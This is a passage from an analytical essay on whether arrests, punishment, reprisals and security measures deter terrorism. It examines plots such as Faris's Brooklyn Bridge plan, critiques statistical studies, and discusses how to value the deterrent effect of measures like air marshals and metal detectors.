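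The FBI's summary of his interviews gives a different reason, which is that Faris thought the attack impossible because of "the construction of the bridge, as well as the amount of traffic". Chief Judge Wilkins (2004) quoted this passage, which does not mention police or guards, when rejecting Faris's appeal in *United States of America, Plaintiff-appellee, v. Iyman Faris, Defendant-appellant*. The two accounts also differ on when he saw the bridge, which was late 2002 according to the Justice Department and 25 February 2003 according to the FBI summary.

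The difference matters because a bridge's strength is not a counterterrorism policy. Faris's expectation of failure may have kept him from trying, but the police deserve credit only if he would have continued without them. Drew Herrick's study of the plot, published as *Case 8* in Mueller (2011), lists both the bridge's design and police patrols, which had been increased after a warning about a possible plot, among Faris's reasons. Without the patrols, Faris would still have faced a bridge he thought he could not bring down. On this evidence, the patrols may have confirmed his decision, but they probably did not cause it.

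Incapacity is at least as good an explanation. The Justice Department reported that Faris had sent several messages saying he could not get the necessary equipment. Herrick wrote that Faris never tried to get it, and doubted that he had the skill to plan a feasible attack. The accounts differ on whether he tried to get the equipment, but in both he lacked it.

Faris sent his message before the FBI came to see him, so disruption did not stop the plot, though it might well have done so later. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *The CIA's Claims and What the Committee Found* reports that the Senate Intelligence Committee traced his identification to a court-approved wiretap on another suspect. Mueller believed that the authorities were already watching him.

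Changed intent is harder to test. Faris may have lost his enthusiasm and reported an obstacle he couldn't overcome because that was safer than telling al Qaeda he wanted to stop. Mueller's account, in which Faris drove over the bridge once and went home with his "curiosity and/or patience exhausted", is consistent with this. The record shows no move to another target, but it covers too short a period to rule out displacement. If the FBI summary has the right date, the agents visited Faris only 22 days after he went to the bridge.

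Faris most likely decided he could not carry out the plan, mainly because of the bridge itself and his lack of equipment. Anyone who read only the Justice Department's announcement would probably count the case as a success for security. The courts did not need to choose between the versions, because they were deciding whether his plea was voluntary and whether he had credibly asserted his innocence, and he helped al Qaeda in every version.

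### Two other cancelled attacks

Sajid Badat, a British man, was supposed to attack an airliner in December 2001, at the same time as Richard Reid, who tried to detonate a bomb in his shoe. Badat withdrew. In January 2002, the FBI told the CIA that Reid had a partner who had "backed out of the operation at the last minute". The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that a 2005 CIA document still listed "Disrupted a shoe-bomb attack" as the result of the agency's information about Badat. British authorities detained him in November 2003, almost two years after he withdrew.

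Disruption therefore does not explain why Badat withdrew, but his withdrawal alone does not show that he was deterred. He might have feared that airport staff would catch him, which would be deterrence by denial. He might instead have decided that killing the passengers was wrong, or not wanted to die. Fear of dying in one's own attack is not deterrence in the sense used here, because the danger comes from the plan and not from anything the defender has done.

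In the other case, Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al Qaeda's second-in-command, called off a poison-gas attack on the New York subway in early 2003, about 45 days before it was due, according to an informant whose account Time published. The informant did not know why. Suskind, in *The Untold Story of al-Qaeda's Plot to Attack the Subway*, describes Vice President Dick Cheney asking whether American pressure had caused the cancellation or whether Zawahiri had thought the attack too small to follow 11 September. The first explanation would support deterrence only if "pressure" meant fear of the consequences and not the loss of people and money. The second would mean that al Qaeda was waiting to do something worse. Law enforcement sources told ABC News, in *Questions Surround Alleged al Qaeda Cyanide Plot*, that there was no evidence of a cell in the United States ready to carry out the attack, so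 al Qaeda may also have been unable to do it. American officials learned who cancelled the attack and roughly when, but could not agree on why.

### What plotters say about themselves

One way to learn why an attack didn't happen is to ask the people involved. Foiled plots are useful because the plotters usually survive, unlike people who complete suicide attacks. Nesser has found that investigations of foiled plots reveal rivalries, friendships and differences of motive within a cell that an outsider could hardly guess. If several members of a group independently describe a finished weapon and a meeting at which they argued about the guards, it also becomes much less likely that the group was simply unable to attack.

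What people say depends on whom they are talking to. Faris had reason to tell al Qaeda that the task was impossible, since this excused him from attempting it. With the FBI, he had reason to seem cooperative and not very dangerous. After his plea, he wanted to withdraw it, and his lawyer told the court that Faris now called the reported facts untrue, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Suspect in Brooklyn Bridge Plot to Withdraw Plea*. A psychiatrist who examined him found a "mix of impetuousness and calculation" that made his motives very hard to judge. Even the coded message, which he sent before his arrest, depends on his later account, because investigators learned from Faris himself what he meant by it.

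Coercion makes testimony much less reliable. The Senate committee concluded that the CIA's brutal interrogations had led to false confessions and fabricated information, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Graphic report on CIA interrogations, torture released by Senate panel* (2014). A prisoner being coerced has a strong reason to say what the interrogator wants to hear. If the interrogator hopes to hear that American pressure worked, the prisoner's saying so is almost no evidence that it did.

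Plotters may also claim better-sounding motives than their real ones without any pressure. Faris said that the American wars in Afghanistan and Iraq had driven him. Herrick checked the dates and found that Faris had gone to the training camp before either war began. Researchers can check a stated reason for stopping in the same way. If a plotter says that new barriers changed his mind, they can find out when the government built the barriers and whether he had stopped preparing before then.

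Memoirs are written later still, when the author knows how everything turned out and has a reputation to protect. A retired minister will be tempted to overstate deterrence by writing that a firm warning prevented an attack, while a former militant may understate it by remembering a crisis of conscience rather than a fear of prison. Both are more believable when they admit something unflattering, such as the militant having been afraid or the minister's warning having made no difference.

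The same caution applies to the captured memo. "The guards were too strong" is a convenient excuse for a commander whose men have lost their nerve or whose money has run out. If such a memo were only twice as likely under deterrence as under the other explanations, instead of ten times, the analyst's belief in deterrence would rise to just 47%.

Even an honest plotter may not know whether the police deterred him. He can report that he noticed the police and was worried about his equipment, but whether he would have carried on if there had been no police is hypothetical, and he may never have considered it. Interviewers can at least ask him directly, and also ask what he did next and what would have made him start again.

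The largest problem is who gets interviewed. Even if prisoners tell the truth, they are the same poor sample as defendants on trial. To correct this, researchers would need to find people from the same circles who considered joining a plot and decided against it. The police may have no file on these people, who also have little to gain by telling a stranger how close they came.

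## Do arrests, prison and reprisals deter, or only remove people?

Researchers who cannot interview the people who stayed out of a plot can instead count the attacks that follow a wave of arrests, a change in sentencing or an air strike. If attacks fall, the cause may be deterrence, incapacitation or both, because someone in custody cannot plant a bomb even if he is not afraid of the police. Governments usually say that the measure deterred the group.

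Suppose a region has 50 militants who each carry out one attack a year, and the police jail ten of them. If attacks fall to 40, removal alone explains the fall. If they fall to 30, fear among the other 40 militants may explain the extra ten, but so may the loss of a bomb-maker several of them relied on. If attacks fall only to 45, the group may have recruited five replacements, or the arrests may have frightened some members and enraged others. Attack counts alone could separate deterrence from removal only if militants were interchangeable.

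The number of arrests is no easier to interpret. Van Dongen (2015) argues in *The science of fighting terrorism* that steady arrests can mean either that a group is shrinking or that it replaces its members as fast as the police catch them. He would trust arrests as a sign of success only against a declining group of known size with little outside support. His example is Action Directe, a French left-wing group of the 1980s that could not replace the members it lost. A weakened group may also attack more for a time to show that it is not finished, as the Real IRA, an Irish republican splinter group, did after its leader's arrest.

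Arrest totals also depend on what the law treats as terrorism. After the British government banned the protest group Palestine Action under counterterrorism powers, the police arrested thousands of people for expressing support for it, typically by holding up signs. Novara Media's *Half of All Terrorism Arrests in Britain Since 9/11 Happened in Past Year* reports that the surge matched all the terrorism arrests of the previous two decades or so. A researcher who used arrest totals to measure a bomber's risk of being caught would wrongly conclude that the risk had soared.

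### What a longer sentence can show

Criminologists have found a way to separate the effect of fear from the effect of removal, at least for a few years. Kessler and Levitt (1998), in *Using Sentence Enhancements to Distinguish between Deterrence and Incapacitation*, studied Proposition 8, a law California voters passed in 1982. It lengthened sentences for repeat offenders convicted of certain serious crimes. These offenders would have gone to prison anyway, so at first the law took no additional offenders off the streets.

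If a new law raises the time a robber serves from five years to ten, he is in prison for the first five years under either law. If robberies fall during those years by more than they would have without the new law, his extra time in prison cannot be the cause, because it has not started. The likely reason is that other people have heard about the longer sentence and been deterred. From the sixth year the law also prevents robberies by incapacitation, so the fall again mixes the two effects.

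Kessler and Levitt's abstract reports a fall of roughly 20 to 40% after three years, compared with crimes that the law did not cover. NBER's *Sentence Enhancements Reduce Crime*, a summary of the same paper, gives 8% after three years and 20% after seven. The smaller, growing figures fit the reasoning better, because incapacitation should make the fall continue after the old sentences would have ended. But the comparison is also valid only if both groups of crimes were following the same trend before the law passed. Webster, Doob and Zimring later examined years that Kessler and Levitt had left out and argued that the covered crimes were already falling by then. This objection may undermine the California result, but it does not affect the reasoning.

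The logic also requires that the law change only the length of sentences. If judges start jailing people who would previously have received probation, the law starts removing people as soon as it takes effect. And if prosecutors bring fewer cases because sentences are harsher, offenders face a longer term but a smaller chance of serving it.

A government could apply the same test to terrorism by raising the sentence for plotting an attack from ten years to twenty and counting attacks over the next decade, but most countries have too few attacks for the test to work. To distinguish an 8% fall from chance at the usual 5% threshold, a country would need about 1,150 attacks before the change and almost as many after it, if attacks occur independently. At ten attacks a year, each period would have to last more than a century.

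The American hijackings of 1961 to 1976 offered one of the better opportunities to test whether harsher punishment deters, because they were frequent and the penalties changed. William Landes's 1978 study of them is the only work on harsher punishment that Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006) thought rigorous enough to include in *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*, a review for the Campbell Collaboration, which compiles evidence on social policy. By their reading, severity had no statistically discernible effect on the number of hijackings, but they warned against taking this as proof that harsher punishment never has an effect.

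Longer sentences might also deter the people who serve them from offending again. Hasisi, Weisburd and colleagues (2020) found that people convicted of terrorism in Israel were less likely to commit further terrorism offences if they had received longer sentences. Fear of returning to prison may be the reason, but so may age. Reoffending declines steeply with age, as the US National Academies note, and a longer sentence means a prisoner is older on release.

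### Arrests in twenty-eight European countries

Most studies of arrests and terrorism have no sudden change in the law to use, so they compare countries or years with more and fewer arrests. *Arrests and convictions but not sentence length deter terrorism* (Wolfowicz, Campedelli and colleagues, 2023) makes this comparison for the EU's member countries from 2006 to 2021, using data from the annual reports of Europol, the EU's police agency. For each country and year, the researchers set out to calculate arrests per attack, charges per arrest, convictions per charge and the average prison sentence. Their main model predicted a country's attack rate from these four figures and the previous year's attack rate.

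In the version with control variables, a 1% higher arrest rate was associated with a 0.017% lower attack rate the next year, and a 1% higher conviction rate with a drop of about 0.09%. Taken at face value, the arrest estimate implies that doubling the arrest rate would cut the next year's attacks by about 1.2%. Higher charge rates and longer sentences were associated with slightly more terrorism.

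Even if these figures were sound, they would not show that anyone was deterred. Many of the people arrested in one year would still have been in custody the next, and the model cannot separate the effect of their absence from the effect of fear on others. One advantage of the design is that Europol counts failed and foiled attacks along with completed ones, so a fall would not simply mean that the police had stopped more plots at the last moment.

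Dividing arrests by attacks also gives countries with less terrorism a higher arrest rate, even if they make no more arrests. Suppose two countries each make 20 arrests every year, but one always has two attacks and the other always has ten. The first has an arrest rate of ten per attack and the second a rate of two. Including the previous year's attacks in the model can correct for this if the attacks are counted correctly.

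It was not right, according to Fitzgerald (2024), who tried to reproduce the study in *Imputations, Inverse Hyperbolic Sines, and Impossible Values*. Wolfowicz and his co-authors had described their outcome as the inverse hyperbolic sine of attacks per 100,000 people. For a rate x, this is ln(x + √(x² + 1)). It behaves much like a logarithm when x is large, but it equals zero when x is zero, where a logarithm is undefined. Economists use it for data with many zeros, and 305 of the 420 country-years in the analysis had no attacks.

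The outcome variable should therefore have been zero in all 305 country-years, but it took 292 different values, all above zero. Nine countries, including Estonia and Luxembourg, had no attacks in the entire period, yet their supposed attack rates rose and fell from year to year. Across the dataset, the variable had a weak negative correlation with the real attack rate (r = −0.107), so lower values were, if anything, associated with more terrorism.

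The predictors also had problems. Arrests per attack cannot be calculated for a year without attacks, which ruled out 301 of the 420 country-years used for the predictors. In 101 of the remaining 119, the "probability of arrest" was above 100%. For Belgium in 2018 it was 16,600%, because police made 166 arrests per attack. Police also made arrests in 134 of the country-years without attacks. Fitzgerald attributes this to suspects from earlier attacks, though arrests for raising money or recruiting would produce the same pattern. Europol's reports also contain no data on charges, and the figures in the charges column most closely match the number of people tried.

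The dataset nevertheless had few visible gaps, because it used zeros where it had no figure. In 240 country-years, it recorded an average sentence of zero because the country had sentenced no terrorists. Luxembourg appeared to give terrorists no prison time for the whole period, although it had no terrorists to sentence. Britain had left the EU and dropped out of Europol's report for 2021, so the dataset gave it zeros for everything that year, although its police arrested 169 people on terrorism charges and its courts convicted 38. Such zeros make attacks and punishment appear to rise and fall together. Fitzgerald estimates that without them at most 180 country-years were usable, 57% fewer than the 420 claimed.

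The published files lacked the data for two control variables, so Fitzgerald reproduced the model without controls, whose results were close to the main ones. He first followed the published formulas. He then tried three unexplained variables in the dataset, which had no gaps and which he suspected the original analysis had used. Finally, he ran a corrected version that used real attack rates and arrests per head, had no invented zeros, and compared each country with itself over time.

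| Effect on the next year's attacks of | Published estimate | Following the published formulas | Using the suspected variables | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrests | −0.018 | 0.00001 | −0.00297 | −0.011 (P = 0.50) |
| Charges | 0.016 | −0.00010 | 0.00356 | 0.019 (P = 0.04) |
| Convictions | −0.113 | −0.00185 | −0.00372 | −0.035 (P = 0.32) |
| Sentence length | 0.012 | 0.00022 | −0.00001 | 0.0008 (P = 0.23) |
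| Country-years | 420 | 112 | 420 | 180 |

Every estimate in the two reproductions is at least 77.7% smaller than the published one. The corrected version uses different units, so its P-values are more informative than the sizes of its estimates. A P-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least as far from zero as the one observed if there were no real relationship. Only the P-value for charges is below 0.05, but four independent tests have about a 19% chance of producing at least one such result by luck. After the standard correction for running several tests, the P-value for charges rises to 0.17, and no estimate differs reliably from zero.

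Arrests may still deter terrorism. The corrected estimates all have the same signs as the published ones, and a sample of 180 country-years, most with little or no terrorism, could easily be too small to detect a modest effect. The study should not count as evidence either way.

Fitzgerald asked the original authors, through the Institute for Replication, how they had built the outcome variable, and they could not answer at the time. The Hebrew University's catalogue entry for the article has only the original abstract, which concludes that apprehension and punishment are associated with less terrorism. The entry carries no notice of a correction, though such catalogues often lag behind journals.

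### Prisoners in Israel and around the world

*Does Incapacitation Effectively Deter the Occurrence of Terror Attacks?* (2025) analyses 177 months of data from Israel between 2009 and 2023. It uses a vector autoregression, a model that predicts each variable from the recent past of all the variables. More imprisonment led to fewer attacks, and so did more injuries to attackers. "Neutralisation", which appears to mean killing attackers, had no significant effect. The paper concludes that imprisonment "consistently acts as a deterrent to terrorism", as does "reducing human capacities" by injuring attackers.

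The model is good at establishing which change came first. Attacks lead to arrests, and arrests also affect attacks. The model allows for both effects, whereas a simple comparison of yearly totals would confuse them. It is less reliable if something else affects both series. A ceasefire, for instance, might reduce attacks in the same months that the courts finish sentencing people from the last wave of violence.

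Monthly national totals cannot show whether imprisonment worked through fear, because they combine the effect of a prisoner's absence with his friends' reaction to it. In the terms used here, a wounded man who can no longer attack is incapacitated, and a jailed man may be too. The result for killings does not help much to separate incapacitation from fear. Killing removes a person at least as surely as prison does and should frighten others at least as much, so both explanations predict an effect that did not appear. Perhaps the killings provoked about as many attacks as they prevented, or many of the attackers expected to die anyway.

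A release of prisoners would be more informative. If a government freed several hundred in an exchange without changing its laws, penalties or policing, those prisoners would be able to attack again, but the official penalty for doing so would be the same. A rise in attacks by them would suggest that prison had prevented attacks by holding them. The test is imperfect because other people may learn from the exchange that a thirty-year sentence can end after five, which would also weaken the threat.

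The effect of arrests can also differ between countries. *Do arrests (and killings) deter violent extremism?* (2025) uses models to estimate how an arrest changes the risk of another violent incident in the period that follows, and finds different effects in Canada and Sweden. The paper warns against generalising from research on a single country. Canada and Sweden are both rich democracies with working courts, so the effect probably differs even more between either of them and a country under military occupation.

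Bove and Böhmelt's *Imprisonment and Terrorism* compared prison populations with terrorist attacks across the world from 1970 to 2017. Countries tended to have slightly fewer attacks after their prison populations grew. For a country with 20 attacks a year, the estimate implies that doubling the number of prisoners would prevent about a quarter of an attack the next year, and about one a year in the long run. The relationship was clearer for domestic terrorism than for attacks that crossed borders, where it could have been due to chance.

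Bove and Böhmelt's figures count all prisoners, most of whom have nothing to do with terrorism. The direct removal of terrorists is therefore a less obvious explanation than in the Israeli study, but this does not show that deterrence is the cause. A government that fills its prisons may also be hiring police, watching dissidents or winning a civil war, and the model controls for only some of this. Bove and Böhmelt present the result as a correlation and leave the mechanism to later research.

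They also describe one way prison can increase terrorism. New inmates need protection and company, and extremist groups can offer both. Abdelhamid Abaaoud, who led the attacks on Paris in 2015, was drawn to militant Islamism in prison, and some of the men he knew there took part in the bombing of Brussels airport the following year. Very few inmates take this path, but an attacker imprisoned for ten years can come out with better contacts. A study that follows a country for only a year or two would record the benefit of removing him but not any harm he does after his release.

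### When punishment provokes attacks

Backlash is an increase in attacks caused by the measure meant to reduce them. Van Dongen writes that anger at the treatment of friends and relatives, including mass arrests, was a strong motive for joining the Provisional IRA. He adds that arresting leaders can leave rivals competing to prove themselves through spectacular attacks.

Backlash makes a null result hard to interpret. Suppose a wave of arrests removes people who would have carried out ten attacks, deters others from carrying out five more, and angers a third group into carrying out fifteen. The number of attacks doesn't change, so a researcher reports that the arrests had no effect, when they had three effects that cancelled out. A government would want to know this if it could keep the first two effects and avoid the third.

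The best-known test comes from Northern Ireland. The criminologists LaFree, Dugan and Korte (2009) estimated how six British measures between 1969 and 1992 changed the risk of a new attack. Most of the evidence pointed to backlash, meaning that the risk rose. The exception was Operation Motorman, an army surge in 1972, after which the risk fell. LaFree had already told Insurance Journal, based on earlier work, that "deterrence by itself hasn't worked very well in practice" (*Study Questions Effectiveness of Efforts to Deter Terrorism*, 2006).

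Because the six measures came at different times, a single trend in the conflict can't easily explain all the results. The study is weaker on why attacks fell after Motorman. In that operation, soldiers retook districts where paramilitaries had moved freely, which would have made attacks harder to prepare whether or not anyone was afraid. Where attacks increased after a measure, some might have happened anyway, because governments tend to crack down when violence is already rising.

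Other researchers have found that force works. Van Dongen cites Hillel Frisch, who found that Palestinian violence declined when Israel used massive force and offered no concessions. He also cites Kim and Yun, who concluded that Turkey's harshest measures against the Kurdish PKK, including the forced displacement of civilians, had the best results. But emptying the villages a guerrilla group depends on for food and recruits mainly reduces what it can do. Kim and Yun's finding is compatible with LaFree's, because a measure can anger people and still leave them unable to act.

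Reprisal air strikes are closer to pure punishment, because they seldom remove many of the people who might attack next. In 1986 the United States bombed Libya after a Libyan-backed attack on a discotheque in West Berlin. Lum and colleagues pooled estimates of what followed and found about 15 more incidents than expected in the short run, with a 95% confidence interval from 3 to 27. Most of the increase was in threats, miscellaneous bombings and incidents without casualties.

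If fear of American bombs had guided these groups' decisions, incidents should have fallen. Better policing cannot explain the increase, as it might explain a rise in foiled plots. But the groups may have brought forward attacks they were already planning, and the studies found no discernible long-run effect. Prunckun and Mohr suggested in 1997 that the raid reduced attacks on American targets over a longer period, but the review excluded their study because its design was too weak.

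### Punishments that remove nobody

A punishment tests deterrence most cleanly when it leaves the number of potential attackers unchanged. Israel's demolition of suicide bombers' homes comes close, since the bomber is already dead and the penalty falls on relatives who may have done nothing. If fewer bombers then come forward, it cannot be because the demolition removed that bomber.

Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor (2015) compared these punitive demolitions with precautionary ones, in which the army destroyed a house because of its location, not anything its owner had done. Both kinds took place during the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000. Suicide attacks rose after precautionary demolitions and fell after punitive ones, though the decrease faded with time and distance.

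The contrast helps to rule out other explanations. Both kinds of demolition bring soldiers and bulldozers into a neighbourhood, so the presence of troops does not easily explain why attacks fell after one kind and rose after the other. General exhaustion with the uprising does not explain it either. The difference is that a family could hope to avoid a punitive demolition if its sons carried out no attacks, but could do nothing to prevent a demolition based on the house's location.

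This is the strongest evidence in this literature that fear of punishment can prevent attacks, but it covers only one tactic in one conflict, and the effect was brief. The army carried out punitive demolitions after attacks, so its other responses, such as searches and arrests nearby, may have contributed to the effect. Even if a punishment deters attacks, that does not make it lawful or just to impose it on a bomber's parents.

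### How much has anyone tested?

Lum and colleagues searched for evaluations of counterterrorism policy and found more than 20,000 publications on terrorism, of which only 354 gave any sign of containing an evaluation. They obtained most of the promising ones and judged that 21 contained even a minimal scientific test. Ten of these used a moderately rigorous method, but three of the ten were medical studies, on subjects such as smallpox vaccination and nerve-agent poisoning, which left seven non-medical evaluations.

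The seven studies were not fully independent. Walter Enders and Todd Sandler co-wrote three of them, and five relied mainly on versions of the same chronology of attacks. Together the studies produced 86 findings. The reviewers' pooled average, offered only as an illustration, was 0.3 more attacks per period, with a confidence interval from about one fewer to 1.6 more. The research therefore did not show whether counterterrorism policies in general had reduced or increased terrorism.

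More evidence exists now. For *Criminal justice interventions for preventing radicalisation, violent extremism and terrorism*, Sydes, Hine and colleagues (2023) screened 63,763 records published between 2002 and 2021 and found 70 eligible studies, 16 of them randomised trials. This total is not directly comparable with the earlier one, because the newer search left out military action and accepted many outcomes besides attacks, including how well organisations shared information. Only 14 of the 70 studies measured terrorist incidents.

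The evidence has its largest gaps where governments make some of their strongest claims about deterrence. Of the 70 studies, 58 concerned the police, few looked at courts or prisons, and none evaluated community supervision of offenders. Only one measured whether attacks had spread or moved elsewhere.

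## Can the deterrent effect of security measures be measured?

Researchers can count arrests and prison sentences, but most of the attacks that guards, scanners and barriers prevent may leave no record. If scanners at a railway station find no bombs in ten years, they may have deterred every group that considered attacking it, or no group may have considered it. A log of detections would not show which is true, because it lists only the people the scanners failed to deter.

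Governments still have to decide how much security to buy. In fiscal year 2015 the United States spent about $800 million on air marshals, armed officers who travel on some passenger flights. Officials at the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the programme, said that deterring attacks was one of the programme's main contributions. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Aviation Security* (2017) that the TSA had no information on whether the marshals or any of its other security measures deterred attacks.

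An agency that values deterrence at zero will spend too little on guards whose presence keeps attackers away, but if it can choose any value, it can make every programme look worthwhile. If a successful attack on an airliner would cost $10 billion, air marshals would pay for themselves by preventing one such attack every twelve and a half years, whether by deterrence or by force. Counting attacks over a decade could not confirm an effect that small.

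### Ranking security measures

Morral and Jackson proposed comparing security measures by their relative deterrent value. In their account, a measure deters mainly by changing what terrorists expect to gain or lose from an attack, and how certain they feel about those expectations. An analyst can rank two measures by estimating these changes, without knowing how many groups want to attack.

In the railway example, attacking was worth 40 to the group and holding back was worth 10. Better defences then cut the chance of success to 20% and the value of attacking to 4. Suppose those defences were scanners, and that a fence would cut the chance of success only to 40%, leaving attacking worth 28. The scanners reduce the value of attacking by 36 and the fence reduces it by 12, so by this measure the scanners are three times as good a deterrent.

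But they do not prevent three times as many attacks. With only the fence in place, attacking is still worth more to this group than holding back, so the fence does not deter it. A group that valued holding back at 30 would give up in either case, so the cheaper measure would be the better purchase. A ranking therefore helps an agency choose between measures, but it does not show how many attacks either one prevents.

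Like Sin's, their framework covers more than persuading a group not to attack at all. It also includes operational and tactical levels, where the group has already decided to attack and the defender tries to influence how or where. *Cognitive Defense*, an article about less sophisticated attackers, says this departs from most scholarship because it treats moving an attack to a less critical target as a possible goal.

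Whether displacement is good or bad depends on where the attack goes. A barrier that moves a bombing from a station, where it would have killed 50 people, to a market, where it kills ten, saves 40 lives. If a barrier at the market moves the bombing to the station instead, it causes 40 more deaths. The manager of the protected site would see a success in both cases, so evaluators have to add up the results for the whole country.

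The same problem affects *The positive force of deterrence*, which uses game theory to estimate the value of steering attackers away from a target. It finds that this effect can multiply the value of a security measure by ten or more, even if the measure is not very good at stopping attacks. The protected target benefits greatly, but the country gains much less if the attackers go somewhere equally valuable. The analysis also implies that a defence must meet a minimum standard to avoid attracting attackers.

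### Splitting the benefit into three

*How to Quantify Deterrence and Reduce Critical Infrastructure Risk* gives the US Department of Homeland Security's basic equation for risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence. In the simplest version, threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds, and consequence is the loss if it does. *A Framework for Estimating the Value of Deterrence* (John, Dillon and colleagues, 2022) divides the benefit of a security measure in the same way, counting a lower probability of attack as deterrence, a better chance of catching the attacker as vulnerability reduction, and a less damaging attack as consequence mitigation.

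Suppose a package of guards, scanners and stronger walls has these effects on a station:

| | Without the package | With the package |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of an attack in a year | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Probability that an attack succeeds | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Loss from a successful attack | $1,000m | $800m |
| Expected loss per year | $50m | $14.4m |

The package saves $35.6 million a year, but the amount due to deterrence depends on the order of the calculation. If an analyst starts with the unprotected station and changes only the probability of attack, the expected loss falls from $50 million to 0.06 × 0.5 × $1,000 million, or $30 million, so deterrence is worth $20 million. If she puts in the better defences first, changing the probability of attack then lowers the expected loss from $24 million to $14.4 million, so deterrence is worth $9.6 million.

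The two answers differ because an attack on a protected station does less harm. Each deterred attack saves an expected $500 million if the station is unprotected, but only $240 million if it has the scanners and walls. The other two benefits depend on the order in the same way.

| Source of benefit | Value if counted first | Value if counted last |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | $20m | $9.6m |
| Lower chance of success | $20m | $9.6m |
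| Smaller loss | $10m | $3.6m |
| Sum | $50m | $22.8m |

Neither column adds up to $35.6 million. The first counts some savings more than once, and the second leaves out savings that two or three of the effects produce together. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint product, averages each effect's contribution over every order in which the effects could be added. It gives deterrence about $14.5 million here and makes the three parts add up to the total, but an agency would seldom face a decision for which that average was relevant.

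The right order depends on what the government is deciding. If it is considering dummy scanners that frighten attackers but detect nothing, it should use the $20 million figure. If it already has real scanners and walls and wants to know how much it gains from attackers knowing about them, it should use the $9.6 million figure.

John and colleagues describe a method that starts with the full countermeasure and removes only its effect on the probability of attack, which amounts to counting deterrence last. But in their example, about sniffer dogs at an airport checkpoint, they count deterrence first. The example uses invented probabilities and losses and leaves out the cost of the dogs.

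| | Without dogs | With dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a bomb attack in a year | 5% | 1% |
| Probability of a firearm attack in a year | 5% | 4% |
| Probability that security misses a bomb | 30% | 10% |
| Probability that security misses a firearm | 30% | 20% |
| Expected loss per year | $44.3m | $8.6m |

The dogs save $35.7 million a year, and John and colleagues attribute $28.2 million of that, or 79%, to deterrence. If they had followed the order in their general description, the figure would be $10.2 million, or 29%. An agency could therefore present its dogs mainly as a deterrent just by choosing the order.

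The estimates in this example also depend heavily on displacement. The text describes attackers as more likely to use firearms once the dogs arrive, but in the calculation the probability of a firearm attack falls from 5% to 4%. If everyone the dogs deterred from bombing used a gun instead, that probability would rise to 9%. The dogs would still save $27.7 million a year, because they make both kinds of attack easier to stop, but deterrence would be worth only $2.2 million if counted last.

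### Where the attack probability comes from

Knowing how much the probability of attack falls is a bigger difficulty than the order. An agency can test how often its dogs find explosives, and engineers can estimate what a bomb would do to a building. But to predict the attacker's decision, John and colleagues write, the defender needs a "theory of mind", meaning some idea of how the attacker sees each measure and weighs the risks. *Defender‐Attacker Decision Tree Analysis to Combat Terrorism*, by Garcia and von Winterfeldt, also treats its probabilities for what attackers will do as expressions of the defender's limited knowledge of them.

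Estimates of the fall in attack probability are therefore usually judgements, and the value of deterrence is proportional to the estimated fall. If the station's guards reduce the probability of attack from 0.10 to 0.09 instead of 0.06, deterrence is worth $5 million if counted first and $2.4 million if counted last. The calculation converts an assumed deterrent effect into dollars but provides no evidence for the assumption.

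Comparing costs and benefits can show whether a belief in deterrence affects the decision to buy a security measure. Even if the package at the station deterred nobody, it would save $26 million a year through better defences. The full estimate, which includes deterrence, is $35.6 million. A government should buy the package for $20 million whatever it thinks about deterrence, and should not pay $40 million even if it accepts the full estimate. Deterrence affects the decision only if the price is between $26 million and $35.6 million. The comparison helps least with programmes such as the air marshals, whose supporters rely on deterrence for much of the benefit.

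Analysts can also calculate how likely an attack would have to be for a security measure to be worth its price. Officials can then debate whether the threat is that high without claiming to have measured it. Von Winterfeldt and O’Sullivan (2006), in *Should We Protect Commercial Airplanes*, studied a plan to protect airliners from shoulder-fired missiles with laser jammers. According to *Valuing a homeland security policy*, they found that the jammers were worth buying if an attack would cost the economy more than $74 billion, its probability over ten years was above 0.37 (about 4.5% a year), and the jammers cost less than about $14 billion.

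Garcia and von Winterfeldt later compared several defences against missiles and rockets, and found that doing nothing was preferable under a wide range of assumptions because the defences were expensive. In 2024 John and his co-authors applied their three-part split to two published analyses of the missile threat, in *Partitioning the Expected Value of Countermeasures with an Application to Terrorism*. These cases are more realistic than the airport dogs example, but the method still depends on estimates of the probabilities of attack.

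Even a good estimate may become outdated. Jackson (2007) warned in *Assessing the Benefits of Homeland Security Efforts* that violent groups change their behaviour when defences limit them, so analysts should not treat the threat as fixed. A group that gives up on the station in the first year may find a way past the scanners by the third. An agency that multiplied the first year's saving by ten would then overstate what the scanners achieve in a decade.

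### Metal detectors and hijackings

The best-known evidence on displacement comes from airports. American airports introduced metal detectors in 1973, and Landes found far fewer hijackings over the next three years. Lum and colleagues also concluded in their review that metal detectors reduced hijackings. A researcher who looked only at hijackings could report that denial had worked, but would miss any shift to other kinds of attack.

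*The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) also examined other kinds of attack. It used quarterly data on transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988 and a model that allows each kind of attack to affect the others. After airports introduced metal detectors, hijackings and attacks on diplomats fell, but kidnappings, other hostage-takings and assassinations rose. A University of Alabama news release about the work, *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, reports Enders's estimate that other complicated operations, such as kidnappings, replaced hijackings one for one.

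If each hijacking prevented by metal detectors was replaced by one other attack, the number of attacks would not have changed. The harm could still have fallen where kidnappings replaced hijackings, since a hijacker may hold a hundred passengers and a kidnapper only one or two. But assassinations are meant to kill, so a shift towards them could have increased deaths. To judge whether the country was safer, researchers would need to compare the numbers of deaths and hostages as well as incidents.

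It is also hard to tell how much of the change was due to screening, because the United States and Cuba signed an agreement on hijackers in early 1973, within weeks of the start of universal screening. Some of the fall in hijackings may be due to Cuba becoming a less attractive destination, and kidnappings may have risen partly for reasons unrelated to airports. A model can adjust for earlier trends, but it cannot easily separate the effects of two changes that happened in the same quarter.

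Hijackers also had different motives. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero found in *Testing a rational choice model* that metal detectors and police at checkpoints made new hijacking attempts less likely overall. But when they separated hijackers by motive, they found that the measures they studied significantly reduced hijackings by people without terrorist aims but not those by terrorists. Someone who hijacks a plane to get to Havana has little reason to kidnap a diplomat if he can't board with a gun. A political group can pressure a government in several ways, so displacement should be more common among the people counterterrorism policy is most meant to stop.

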